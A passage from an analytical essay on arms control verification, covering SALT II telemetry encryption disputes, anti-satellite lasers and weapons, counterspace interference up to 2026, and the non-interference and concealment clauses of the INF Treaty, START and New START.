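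Article XV of SALT II repeated the three monitoring paragraphs of 1972 almost unchanged, including the exemption for current practices. The new wording was in the attached statements, which appear with the treaty in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. An agreed statement defined deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification" by national technical means. The first common understanding applied the ban on these measures to testing, including attempts to hide which missile belonged with which launcher.

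The second common understanding left each party "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption". But it forbade "deliberate denial of telemetric information", including by encryption, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Since it named encryption only as an example, the rule could also cover on-board recording or a deliberately weak signal.

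Under this rule a Soviet designer could encode readings about guidance, because SALT II did not limit accuracy, but could not encode the fuel flow of a missile whose weight was in question. American military planners would have liked both. The paper *SALT II* calls this distinction "relevance", meaning that a government verifying a treaty needs to know only the qualities of a weapon that the treaty limits, which is less than its military intelligence wants. The paper treats this as the key to the worries about the lost Iranian posts.

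A ban on concealment protects only the information that the agreement's limits make relevant. The same encrypted broadcast from a missile test could be allowed under a limit on launchers but become a violation under a limit on throw-weight.

### A compromise with a catch

Some American officials wanted a simpler rule, and Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, favored a total ban on encoding. The compromise came out of talks in December 1978 between US secretary of state Cyrus Vance and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko. Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko accepted a ban on denying telemetry where the denial impeded verification, and said that the commission could consider disputes about it.

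Vance and Gromyko agreed less clearly on what the ban covered. Vance told Gromyko that "the 29 July practice", evidently an earlier coded test, would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, dated 23 December, Vance wrote that Gromyko "did not contradict" this. The American delegates had also relied on Soviet silence in early 1972, when they planned their statement on satellites, but the Soviets did not stay silent.

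That same month, during the talks, the Soviets encoded signals from a test of the SS-18, their heaviest ICBM. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* reports that Washington told Moscow such encoding would violate the new treaty, and at first got no response. Another press report, *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, states that the Soviets had accepted that the treaty would prohibit encoding some messages about new or modified missiles.

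In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator who could not support the treaty called the December formula a "Catch 22". That description is fair because analysts who cannot read a channel will struggle to show that it carried something the treaty limited, and the other side can always say that it carried guidance data. The best evidence is indirect. If the channels that analysts can read no longer include fuel flow, and no other sensor supplies it, it is probably among the encrypted data.

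### The dispute of the 1980s

President Ronald Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that Soviet encryption violated SALT II. The Senate had never ratified the treaty, which complicated the charge. According to the fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984), until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, international law had obliged both countries not to defeat its object and purpose. After that, both governments had said they would respect its terms, which the administration called a political commitment. The administration concluded that the Soviets had violated the legal obligation before 1981 and the political commitment afterward.

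The public finding gave few technical details. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985), a Washington Times article, described a secret version of the case, which covered tests of two ICBMs, the SS-24 and SS-25, and a new submarine missile. According to the secret report, the United States had no other normally available source for the missing data in any of these cases. This was the right argument because the treaty's test was whether the denial impeded verification, not how much the Soviets had encoded.

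For the same reason, the percentage of telemetry the Soviets encoded does little to settle whether they broke the rule. A list of alleged violations printed in the Congressional Record included the charge that they encoded 95 to 100 percent of the telemetry from several missiles. If they did, they were very probably hiding something relevant. But even encoding 5 percent could have broken the rule if it hid the fuel flow, while encoding half might have been legal.

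The Americans needed the data to judge, for example, whether the Soviet SS-25 missile was permitted. The Soviets had declared the SS-24 as their one permitted new type and argued that the SS-25 was not new. If it was an existing type with a single warhead and a device for aiming it, its reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a country from testing a missile with one light warhead and later adding more. In 1984 the administration called the SS-25 a "probable" violation of the limit on new types. It added that even if the SS-25 was not new, it broke the half-weight rule, based on the only test for which the administration had data.

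In a February 1985 letter, Reagan upgraded the first charge to a definite violation (Reagan Library, 1985). The administration had therefore reached a firm conclusion about the missile despite the encryption. That weakens the claim that encryption made verification impossible, but encryption only had to impede verification to violate the treaty. The year's delay and the reliance on a single test are reasonable evidence that it did.

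Most of what is known about the Soviet replies comes second-hand, from Gertz's account of the American report. The Soviet commissioner denied concealing data on an SS-25 test, and added that the two sides "have no strict obligations to act in accordance" with an unratified treaty. This legal argument had some merit after 1981, but it did not address the charge that Moscow was breaking a promise it had repeated since then. The Soviets could also have argued that they encoded the signals to protect military secrets, since telemetry helps an enemy assess a missile and design defenses against it. Motive mattered here, as it had with the silo shelters, because the agreed definition of concealment required a deliberate attempt to impede verification.

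The commissioner also asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up. They refused, because an answer would have shown the Soviets the limits of American receivers. Sidney Graybeal had defended vague wording in 1979 partly to avoid such disclosures. His argument is sound, but the Soviet question was also fair. The treaty permitted some encryption, so a government trying to comply had to know which readings the other side needed. Without an answer, its only safe course was to stop encrypting altogether, which the treaty did not require.

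The two sides never resolved their dispute over encryption. In the 1970s the Soviets had taken down nets after American complaints, but Reagan (1987), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, wrote that they had not corrected any of the SALT II violations the administration had found. The violations listed in the report included "extensive encryption" and concealing the association between a missile and its launcher during testing. By then the United States had stopped observing the treaty, a decision Reagan announced in May 1986 and attributed mainly to Soviet noncompliance.

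### Handing over the tapes

The dilemma returned in the negotiations for START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. In November 1990 the National Security Council staff asked what the intelligence agencies would want specified if the United States had to define the telemetry that Soviet missiles broadcast. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) suggested parameters but preferred to avoid defining the telemetry. Its *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) recommended that the Soviets at least keep the transmitter power and signal characteristics they were already using. The treaty could call these practices "sufficient" for monitoring, and the two sides could also exchange tapes.

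In 1972 the wording on current practices had let a country go on hiding whatever its normal methods hid, whereas the 1990 proposal would have used current practices as a limit and forbidden it to hide more. The proposal had a drawback, because the office considered the data it was getting "adequate but not robust". Admiral Studeman reportedly wanted to negotiate detailed technical parameters from the start, while other officials expressed great concern about doing so. When the office released the memo in 2019, it still withheld the parameters.

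START, signed in July 1991, largely avoided the need to specify them. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from its tests of ICBMs and submarine missiles and, with limited exceptions, could not encrypt it or keep it on board. It also had to give the other side tapes of the broadcast and of any on-board recordings it recovered. The deadline for handing over the tapes is 50 days after the test in the version of the protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists and 65 in another. A summary with each tape identified the missile, the test date and the recording speed.

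According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the protocol also required each side to demonstrate at the outset how to play back its tapes. If the recipient complained that a tape was incomplete or of poor quality, the other side had 30 days to explain the problem or, if possible, supply a new copy. The recipient could then raise any remaining doubts with the treaty's compliance commission.

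Because the obligation covered all the readings, the Americans did not have to tell the Soviets which ones they needed or could intercept. A tape also gave them a clean copy of a signal that their own receivers might have picked up badly. Interception was still useful because analysts could check the tape against the signals they had recorded themselves. But monitoring was no longer purely unilateral, since the country being observed supplied part of the evidence. That country also still decided what its instruments would measure.

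The New START treaty of 2010 kept the exchange of telemetry but made it much smaller. The two sides shared telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five each per year, and each chose which of its own launches to include. New START did not limit throw-weight, and inspectors could check the number of warheads on deployed missiles directly, so neither government needed test data to verify the treaty's central limits. The treaty had no general ban on encrypting telemetry from other launches.

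## Lasers and anti-satellite weapons as interference

On 18 October 1975 an American early-warning satellite, 22,300 miles above the Indian Ocean, detected a flash from the Soviet Union about a thousand times brighter than a missile launch. The satellite's infrared sensors then blacked out, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*. Some American experts thought the Soviets might have deliberately blinded the satellite with a laser. If so, the Soviet Union had probably broken its 1972 promise not to interfere with national technical means.

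### What the satellites saw

Aviation Week published the story on 8 December under the headline "Anti-Satellite Laser Use Suspected". *Blinding Satellites* (2004), a post by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, quotes the magazine's account. The magazine put the energy at 10 to 1,000 times that of an ICBM launch or a natural source such as a forest fire or volcano. It counted five such incidents since 18 October, and in at least one the radiation lasted more than four hours. On 17 and 18 November, the infrared horizon sensors on two other Air Force satellites, in long elliptical orbits, had similar trouble over the Soviet Union. The magazine knew of no permanent damage to the sensors.

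The comparison with forest fires and volcanoes left out gas pipeline fires, which burn hotter, so it only seemed to rule out an innocent cause. Donald Rumsfeld, the new secretary of defense, played down the laser theory at his first meeting with reporters. The Pentagon then released background material attributing the events to breaks in Soviet gas pipelines. By July 1979 the State Department treated the matter as settled. In the compliance report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, it wrote that several large fires along broken pipelines had caused the events, that no questionable Soviet activity was involved, and that American monitoring had not suffered.

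The State Department did not explain how analysts matched the flashes to the fires. Its conclusion still fits the public facts well, since escaping gas can burn for hours. Lewis points out that a warning satellite has to be sensitive enough to notice a missile, so a much brighter source can temporarily blind it. The absence of damage is weaker evidence, because a government testing a laser might also have avoided causing damage.

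Some officials still suspected the Soviets after the official analysis gave an innocent explanation. In January 1988 the news agency UPI (1988) quoted an Air Force official who suspected that the Soviets had blinded American satellites that watched for launches over the Indian Ocean. Another intelligence source claimed that the Soviets had apparently been trying to destroy equipment, not just disrupt it. Both sources were anonymous and they disagreed about the purpose, so their claims are weaker evidence than the official analysis. However, an administration that wanted SALT II ratified had reason to welcome an innocent explanation.

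### Telling an attack from an accident

When a satellite's sensor stops giving useful readings, its operators can't tell from that alone whether a part failed or something bright overwhelmed it. Even if they establish that a laser hit the satellite, it may not have been an attack. Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, found several cases in NASA's archives from the late 1970s and 1980s in which the Soviet Union had tracked American spacecraft with ground-based lasers. Astronomers also shine powerful lasers into the sky to correct for atmospheric blurring, and the US Air Force has required observatories to submit their plans days in advance so that no beam hits a passing satellite by accident.

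American intelligence agencies built instruments for this problem. The HEXAGON and KENNEN satellites had "minimal" sensors for verifying a laser attack, according to a 1976 National Reconnaissance Office study described in The Space Review's *Battle for the heavens*. The office planned a fuller set to detect other threats and "reduce ambiguities". The Space Review also reports that the CIA had a telescope called Lazy Cat at its listening post in Iran, designed to detect lasers aimed at satellites when the skies were clear.

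Timing can also be evidence, because accidents such as pipeline breaks would not regularly coincide with missile tests. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* cited reports that the Soviets were jamming American satellites that monitored missile tests, and that the jamming coincided with the flights. This pattern would be good evidence of intent, and interference with test monitoring is close to the main thing the clause forbids. But the foundation relied on unnamed intelligence experts and used their claims to argue for completing the tests of an American anti-satellite weapon.

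The United States apparently did similar things. As the Cold War was ending, the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* reported that the United States used lasers against Soviet satellites. One source said that if the effort had failed, it was because the equipment "wasn't powerful enough". Another official thought it more effective to interfere electronically between a satellite and its ground station than to damage the satellite's equipment. If the satellites were used to check compliance with the ABM Treaty, deliberately disrupting them was the same conduct that Americans had suspected in 1975.

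In its 1979 report, the State Department wrote that blinding a satellite with something like a laser could violate both the non-interference promise and the concealment ban. A beam that dazzles a camera over a missile base both disables the camera and hides the base. The satellite in the 1975 incident was mainly meant to warn of an attack, so it is less clear that the clauses covered it. But a satellite that detects launches can also help monitor missile tests, which makes it at least arguably a means of verification. A separate 1971 US–Soviet agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war required each government to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with missile-warning systems.

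### Building a weapon and using it

An anti-satellite weapon can do much more harm than a temporary dazzle. Some Americans alleged that the Soviet program to develop one violated the 1972 promise. The State Department concluded in 1979 that the agreements did not prohibit developing such a weapon, but did prohibit its "actual use" against American national technical means, which had not occurred.

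The history of the weapons supports this reading. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, dates the first test to 1959, when an American missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite. The US Army kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific in 1963 and 1964, and the Air Force kept others on Johnston Island until 1970. The Air Force didn't formally decommission its system until 1975, three years after the promise. The Soviets began their own tests in 1968, and those in 1970 alarmed the NATO allies. Because both countries had tested such weapons before 1972, negotiators who wanted to ban them would have needed to say so.

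Other treaties restricted some kinds of anti-satellite weapon:

- Under the test-ban treaty of 1963, no party could test a weapon in space that depended on a nuclear explosion.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It does not ban a nuclear-armed interceptor that flies straight up to its target without entering orbit.
- The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defenses also covered any anti-satellite weapon that could stop long-range missiles.

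None of these applied to the main Soviet weapon, a satellite that maneuvered close to its target and showered it with metal fragments.

The non-interference promise therefore looks fragile. Satellites can watch a country spend months digging silos beyond an agreed limit, but a country can build an anti-satellite weapon, test it and put it on alert without violating anything. The first violation is the attack itself, which may also destroy the victim's best means of seeing what comes next. By 1976 the National Reconnaissance Office had stopped assuming that its satellites were safe. In its study, the office judged that the Soviet interceptor could reach 2,500 nautical miles and that a powerful ground-based laser might already be in operation. In 1978 the CIA's Stansfield Turner said that the "Russians can kill us in space" (Bateman, 2020, *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic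 Space Weapons*).

Defenders of the promise can reply that it was meant for peacetime. A government that destroyed a rival's monitoring satellite in peacetime could not claim that the satellite was a legitimate target, and would put at risk both the limits on its rival's missiles and the protection of its own satellites. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted a modest version of this argument. It thought the SALT agreements gave some protection against peacetime attack, but only to satellites used to verify the agreements, and none to systems that supported combat during a war.

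The promise was only one deterrent to an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of ASAT Programs* (2019) warns that the loss of an important satellite can quickly escalate a conflict, which would be true without any treaty. The promise probably added the most deterrence when a government was considering destroying a satellite during a crisis but hoped to avoid war. It did much less to deter a few seconds of dazzling, because a violation has few consequences for the attacker if the victim cannot prove who was responsible.

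### Attempts to ban the weapons

After the Soviets resumed testing anti-satellite weapons in 1976, President Jimmy Carter proposed in March 1977 that both countries give up the ability to destroy observation satellites. Meanwhile, his Defense Department accelerated its military space programs. The two governments held three rounds of talks, in Helsinki in June 1978 and in Bern and Vienna in the first half of 1979. Buchheim, the American commissioner, led the US delegation for most of them.

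The Soviets had an anti-satellite weapon that the Americans considered operational, but the United States had not yet tested its newer and potentially better one. A short moratorium would have stopped Soviet tests while American engineers continued work on the ground, whereas a permanent test ban could have left the United States behind.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a weapon. Gleason, a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, recounts that the Soviets wanted to include the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown, because it could maneuver and had a robotic arm. *Legality of Antisatellites* (1980) explains that a shuttle crew could use the arm to attach a destructive device to a satellite or bring the satellite back to Earth. Since almost any maneuverable satellite can ram another, the Americans wanted limits only on weapons built to attack satellites. The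 negotiators also discussed a rule against one country's satellite touching another's or changing its orbit. The talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

The Soviets then submitted two draft treaties to the United Nations. The 1981 draft would have banned weapons in orbit and forbidden states to "destroy, damage, or disturb the normal functioning" of other members' space vehicles. This was broader than the 1972 promise because it covered satellites with no role in verification. But both superpowers could have kept their existing weapons, and the draft did not make clear whether disturbing a satellite included jamming it. The 1983 draft went further and would have banned tests and required states to destroy their existing systems. However, it did not define an anti-satellite system, and it would have banned military uses of manned spacecraft. Although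 the treaty was meant to protect satellites, this ban could have stopped the shuttle from launching American monitoring satellites as planned.

President Reagan's administration refused to negotiate on either draft. In March 1984 it told Congress that it had found no further agreement in the overall interest of the United States and its allies, citing the difficulty of verification. Gleason argues that its main reason was to protect plans for missile defenses in space, and that it preferred not to say so. Verification was also a real problem, because inspectors as well as planners would have had difficulty telling an anti-satellite weapon from a missile interceptor.

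For fiscal year 1984, Congress barred spending on tests of explosive or inert anti-satellite weapons against objects in space unless the president certified that the tests were necessary and that the administration was negotiating in good faith for a ban. The following year, it relaxed the condition on negotiations and limited the tests to three.

Since 2008 China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States has called it fundamentally flawed, partly because nobody can define such a weapon or verify its absence. Gleason recommends limiting dangerous behavior instead. A ban on destructive tests is the easiest such limit to verify, because other countries can track the fragments a test leaves. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The pledge doesn't bind other countries, but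 it may still influence them. *Antisatellite weapons and international law* draws a parallel with anti-personnel landmines, whose use has declined markedly even among countries outside the treaty that bans them.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to disrupt or destroy space systems. According to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026), the United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals. The foundation found that only non-destructive methods are being used in active conflicts.

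Jamming is the most common of these. Victoria Samson, who co-edited the foundation's report, said at a May 2026 event that "pretty much everyone jams" (transcript in CSIS, *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, 2026). In January Iran fed false navigation signals to terminals of Starlink, the satellite internet service, and briefly cut off its own population during protests. This affected receivers on the ground, not the satellites. A monitoring satellite is vulnerable in a similar way, because its pictures are useless if they cannot reach the ground. A non-interference clause that protected only the spacecraft would not cover one of the cheapest ways to defeat a monitoring satellite.

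Cyberattacks make attribution even harder. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia–Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. In one case, a pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that sells radar images to Ukraine, but published the address of a European Space Agency website. A victim may therefore struggle to tell whether it was the intended target.

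There is less public evidence of dazzling. France and Germany have expressed interest in lasers that could disable satellites without destroying them, which suggests more governments will soon be able to do what the Soviets were accused of in 1975.

Close approaches are easier to observe but harder to interpret. American surveillance satellites flew near three Chinese ones, according to Samson and Brett, and China and Russia have each held exercises in which their own satellites maneuvered around one another. In May 2026 Clayton Swope of CSIS, a Washington research institute, wrote that four of the five satellites Russia had launched in April had since moved into the same orbital plane as an ICEYE satellite. A satellite in the same plane as its target needs relatively little fuel to reach it. Swope considered the move threatening, but also suggested that Russia might be testing whether one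 radar satellite could interfere with another. Sharing an orbital plane is not itself interference, so even a treaty like the ABM Treaty would not have forbidden it. Samson warned that much of the public information comes from American companies, which seldom discuss what American satellites do.

Destructive tests have a longer-lasting effect. Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, and 2,773 of them, about 40 percent, are still in orbit. A country that blows up its own satellite does not immediately interfere with anyone's monitoring. If a fragment hits a foreign reconnaissance satellite years later, the satellite's owner may not be able to tell what happened, and the testing country will not have intended the collision.

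Swope thinks the old restraint is weakening. During the Cold War, governments hesitated to disturb satellites because they might be national technical means or part of the control of nuclear weapons. Now they interfere with satellites in smaller conflicts and find few consequences. This is a plausible account of jamming in Ukraine and the Middle East, but it does not show that Russia, China or the United States has become willing to disable the satellites the others use to watch its nuclear forces. However, a satellite often serves both nuclear and conventional purposes, and habits formed in one kind of conflict may carry over to another.

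### Commercial satellites

The 1972 clauses do not say who must own a national technical means. They refer to means a party has "at its disposal" and protect the means "of the other Party". If a government hires a company's satellite to photograph missile bases on its instructions, there is a good case that the satellite is at its disposal. The case is much weaker if the government buys a picture from a public archive, because the company took that picture for its own reasons and could have sold it to anyone. If one such purchase were enough, a government could extend treaty protection to most of the world's imaging satellites, and its rival would not know which ones it must not interfere with.

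The Outer Space Treaty does not settle the question. Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' space activities and requires them to authorize and supervise those activities, but Lawfare notes that this does not automatically make every commercial image attributable to a state. A government may also be responsible for what a company's satellite does without being able to claim the satellite as its own means of verification.

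Even on a generous reading, the ICEYE satellite would not have qualified as a national technical means of verification, because it belongs to a Finnish company and Ukraine uses the company's images to fight a war, not to verify an arms agreement with Russia. Commercial ownership gives a satellite limited protection in wartime. Duke University's *Are commercial satellites used for intelligence-gathering in attack planning targetable?* (2021) argues that no treaty or customary rule forbids attacking a commercial satellite when the use of force is otherwise justified and the attacker follows the ordinary rules on targeting.

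Commercial images can also become unavailable without any interference. Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* describes how the American company Planet delayed the release of images from a conflict, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days, before restricting their distribution further. A government that relied on those images to check an agreement could lose access to them because of a supplier's decision, even if the other side had committed no violation.

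Any one satellite matters less when many suppliers sell images. Samson doubted American claims of "space superiority" over Iran in 2026 because Iran could still get images from Russia and China, including commercial ones. A government worried about its monitoring satellites could also get images from several suppliers. Blinding dozens of satellites with different owners would be harder than blinding three or four large ones, and harder to pass off as an accident.

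### Protection without a treaty clause

With New START over, the general law of space matters more. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to act in accordance with international law, including the United Nations Charter, which restricts the use of force but allows self-defense. The treaty also requires a state to consult others before an activity that might cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful use of space. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these rules gave satellites some legal protection but considered its precise nature unclear, because the treaty's drafters had not written it to limit deliberate hostile acts.

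The superpowers interpreted the treaty more broadly than its text. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk* reports that during the Cold War they took it to protect satellites used for early warning, verification and crisis communication, but not those used for aggression. That distinction is difficult to apply to a satellite that has both kinds of use.

The law is clearest on radio interference. International telecommunication rules allocate frequencies and orbital positions so that satellites can operate without harmful interference, and Chen (2024), in *The Legal Implications of Interference with Space Signals*, stresses that both these rules and space law apply to intentional interference. Breaking Defense's *New legal manual on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive* (2022) reports that legal scholars agree that international law prohibits jamming and hacking satellites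 in peacetime. Jamming is frequent, which suggests that this consensus has had little effect on countries at war or close to it.

The *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (Jakhu and Freeland, 2022) sets out 52 rules that an international group of experts agreed on after six years of work, but the experts could not agree on laser dazzling. If a government deliberately blinded a foreign satellite for a few minutes today, as Americans suspected had happened in 1975, and no treaty between the two countries protected the satellite, lawyers would disagree about whether it had broken the law, even if everyone knew who had done it.

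## The clauses in later treaties, from 1979 to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, repeated the 1972 promise of non-interference in SALT II (1979), the INF Treaty (1987), START (1991) and New START (2010). They barely changed its wording, but they rewrote the ban on concealment and kept adding steps that the observed country had to take to help the observer, because the later treaties limited things that are harder to see than a missile silo.

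### SALT II: counting what leaves the building

SALT II kept the three monitoring paragraphs from the 1972 agreements and added rules on telemetry and silo shelters. It still relied on national technical means rather than a physical presence on the other side's territory, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

Missiles with several warheads were the new difficulty. SALT II limited launchers and heavy bombers to a total of 2,400, which was to fall to 2,250. Within that total, it limited ballistic missiles with several warheads to 1,200. Satellites could not be used to count the warheads inside a closed silo, so the negotiators tied the limits to features visible to satellites.

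*1979 SALT II* (1979) set when a weapon started to count. The launchers on a new submarine counted once it began sea trials, and most other weapons counted once they left the building where they were assembled. This made the old dispute about roofed shipyards less important, because submarine launchers still under a roof did not yet count.

Another was to require visible differences between airplanes. A country that converted a bomber to other work could take it off the count only if the airplane had "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed whether it could still do a bomber's job, so repainting it was not enough. The treaty also applied some rules to whole types. If one bomber was equipped for ballistic missiles with several warheads, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them.

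The two governments also had to maintain an agreed data base of their weapons by category, which the 1972 agreements had lacked. Each side could now use satellites to check a number the other had declared, which is easier than estimating the number without a declaration.

### The INF Treaty brings in inspectors

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Article XII repeated the promise of non-interference but changed the concealment ban in two ways (Reagan Library, 1987).

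The negotiators dropped the word "deliberate", so any concealment measure that impeded verification was now a violation, regardless of intent. They also replaced the current-practices exemption with one that allowed covers within a missile's deployment area if they were associated with "normal training, maintenance and operations". The new exemption expressly included shelters against the weather. A crew could put a net over a launcher on exercise inside its deployment area, but the exemption did not apply to a net over the same launcher at a factory.

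The exemption did allow arguments about purpose again, because somebody still had to judge what was normal. But a dispute would concern only one marked area and the three years in which the missiles were being destroyed. Soldiers also hide mobile missiles from the enemy, and neither army would have accepted a rule against doing so while it still had the missiles.

Inspectors became necessary because the treaty limited the missiles themselves, including those in storage, and banned their production. Satellites could not count stored missiles, so each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and the other side sent inspectors to check it. They first visited the listed bases and support sites in a 60-day period after the treaty took effect. After that, each side could make 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or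 185 in all. This quota did not cover factories.

Under the treaty, each side posted inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked from outside like a stage of the banned SS-20. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of arms control data by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published by Uppsala University. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

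In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is a good record, although it would not include a violation that nobody ever detected. Detection was not enough to preserve the INF Treaty. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile and withdrew in August 2019, ending the treaty and its non-interference clause.

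### Opening the roofs

The permitted missile from Votkinsk was the SS-25, which traveled on a large truck. At its bases, the trucks were kept in garages with roofs that could open. The INF Treaty did not limit the SS-25, so inspectors had no general right to enter these bases, and a few SS-20s could have been hidden in the closed garages. The third paragraph of Article XII therefore provided for opening the roofs so that satellites could photograph the inside.

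The procedure ran as follows:

1. The observing government sent a request through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent communications link between the two capitals, and named one base.
2. Within six hours, the other side had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at that base. It also had to take every missile on its launcher completely out of the garages and leave it in the open, with no concealment.
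3. The roofs stayed open and the missiles stayed outside until twelve hours after the request had arrived.

Each side could make up to six requests per calendar year, for one base at a time. The right did not extend to SS-25 bases on the sites of former INF bases, presumably because inspectors could already visit those.

The timing gave a satellite at least six hours to photograph the missiles, so the observer had to plan the request around an orbit. If a satellite was due over the base at eleven in the morning, the request had to arrive between eleven the night before and five that morning. If it came earlier, the crews could have put the missiles away before the satellite passed, and if it came later, they might not yet have brought them out. Even with the right timing, cloud could block the view and waste one of the six requests.

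The six hours of notice were also the weak point. Article XII did not forbid the Soviets from driving a launcher off the base before the display began, so a banned missile could have been in a forest by the time the roofs opened. But the Soviets could not choose the base or the day. To cheat regularly, they would have needed crews ready to leave at any hour at every base with a banned missile. A convoy of heavy trucks leaving just after a request would also have looked odd if any sensor detected it.

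Both countries had this right, but the United States had no road-mobile ICBMs, so in practice only the Soviet Union had to open roofs. The clause was to last until a treaty on strategic arms entered into force, but for no more than three years. The INF Treaty took effect in June 1988, so the right ended in June 1991, before START entered into force in December 1994.

Under the 1972 clauses a government could leave an existing roof as it was, but the INF procedure required it to open the roof on request. This is the main difference between a ban on concealment and a cooperative measure. The INF procedure avoided the kind of argument about motive that the Minuteman shelters had caused, because compliance depended only on whether the missiles were outside within six hours of the request.

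### START and New START: warheads

START limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with 6,000 warheads attributed to them. It kept the promise of non-interference and the ban on concealment, again without the word "deliberate". It also kept the open display of mobile launchers and extended it to bombers. To eliminate B-52s under the treaty, the Americans cut them up and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph.

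Satellites could not count warheads, so the limit on them made inspectors necessary here too. Baker points out that the two governments had tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, where more was at stake.

A third strategic treaty, signed in Moscow in 2002, had no verification provisions of its own and relied on START's, as Krepon noted. START ended in December 2009, and New START did not enter into force until February 2011.

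New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Its Article X repeated the promise of non-interference in wording close to that of the INF Treaty. The ban on concealment did not apply to weather shelters or to cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases.

START had generally attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually mounted on each deployed missile, which required inspectors to look at them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes the procedure. The inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts opened its front section, with a shroud over the reentry vehicles to protect their design. The inspectors counted the bumps in the shroud and compared the total with the number the hosts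 had declared for that missile. If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with radiation detectors.

Each side could make ten visits of this kind a year, plus eight to other sites, such as storage and repair facilities. The inspections covered only a small sample, but they worked as a deterrent because the host did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. Mobile launchers were hard to check even with inspectors on the ground. The host had an hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base, and American inspectors found that an hour was often long enough for the Russians to move their launchers out.

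### Whether the clauses stayed bilateral

The Uppsala analysis covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all 10 non-interference clauses and all 7 concealment bans in the data are bilateral. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty that did not obstruct national technical means "would be novel".

The texts of two multilateral treaties conflict with this. Krepon had already pointed to both in 2010.

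The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy equipment. Its Article XV gives each party the right to use "national or multinational technical means" of verification, forbids the others to interfere with them and bans concealment that impedes them. Closely following the INF Treaty, it exempts concealment that is part of normal training, maintenance or operations. The word "multinational" was new, and it mattered to the smaller states because most of them had no reconnaissance satellites and could benefit only from shared ones.

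The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a narrower clause. Under Article IV, parties may not interfere with national technical means that operate in accordance with international law, including respect for the sovereignty of states. The same article preserves their right to protect sensitive places unrelated to the treaty. Unlike the 1972 agreements, the treaty has no general ban on concealment.

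So there are at least two multilateral promises of non-interference and one multilateral ban on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not list the treaties behind their totals, but they discuss the test ban's monitoring stations, so they probably classified its clause differently instead of leaving the treaty out. It is harder to guess how they handled the European treaty, whose wording is almost identical to the bilateral clauses.

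The general pattern in the Uppsala data still holds. Most of these clauses are bilateral, and neither of the two exceptions relied on satellites alone. The European treaty had inspectors, and the test ban has a worldwide network of sensor stations. Both exceptions give little protection today, because Russia left the European treaty in November 2023 and the test ban has never entered into force. Negotiators can use them as precedents for drafting a multilateral clause, but not for operating an agreement that depends on one.

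### After 5 February 2026

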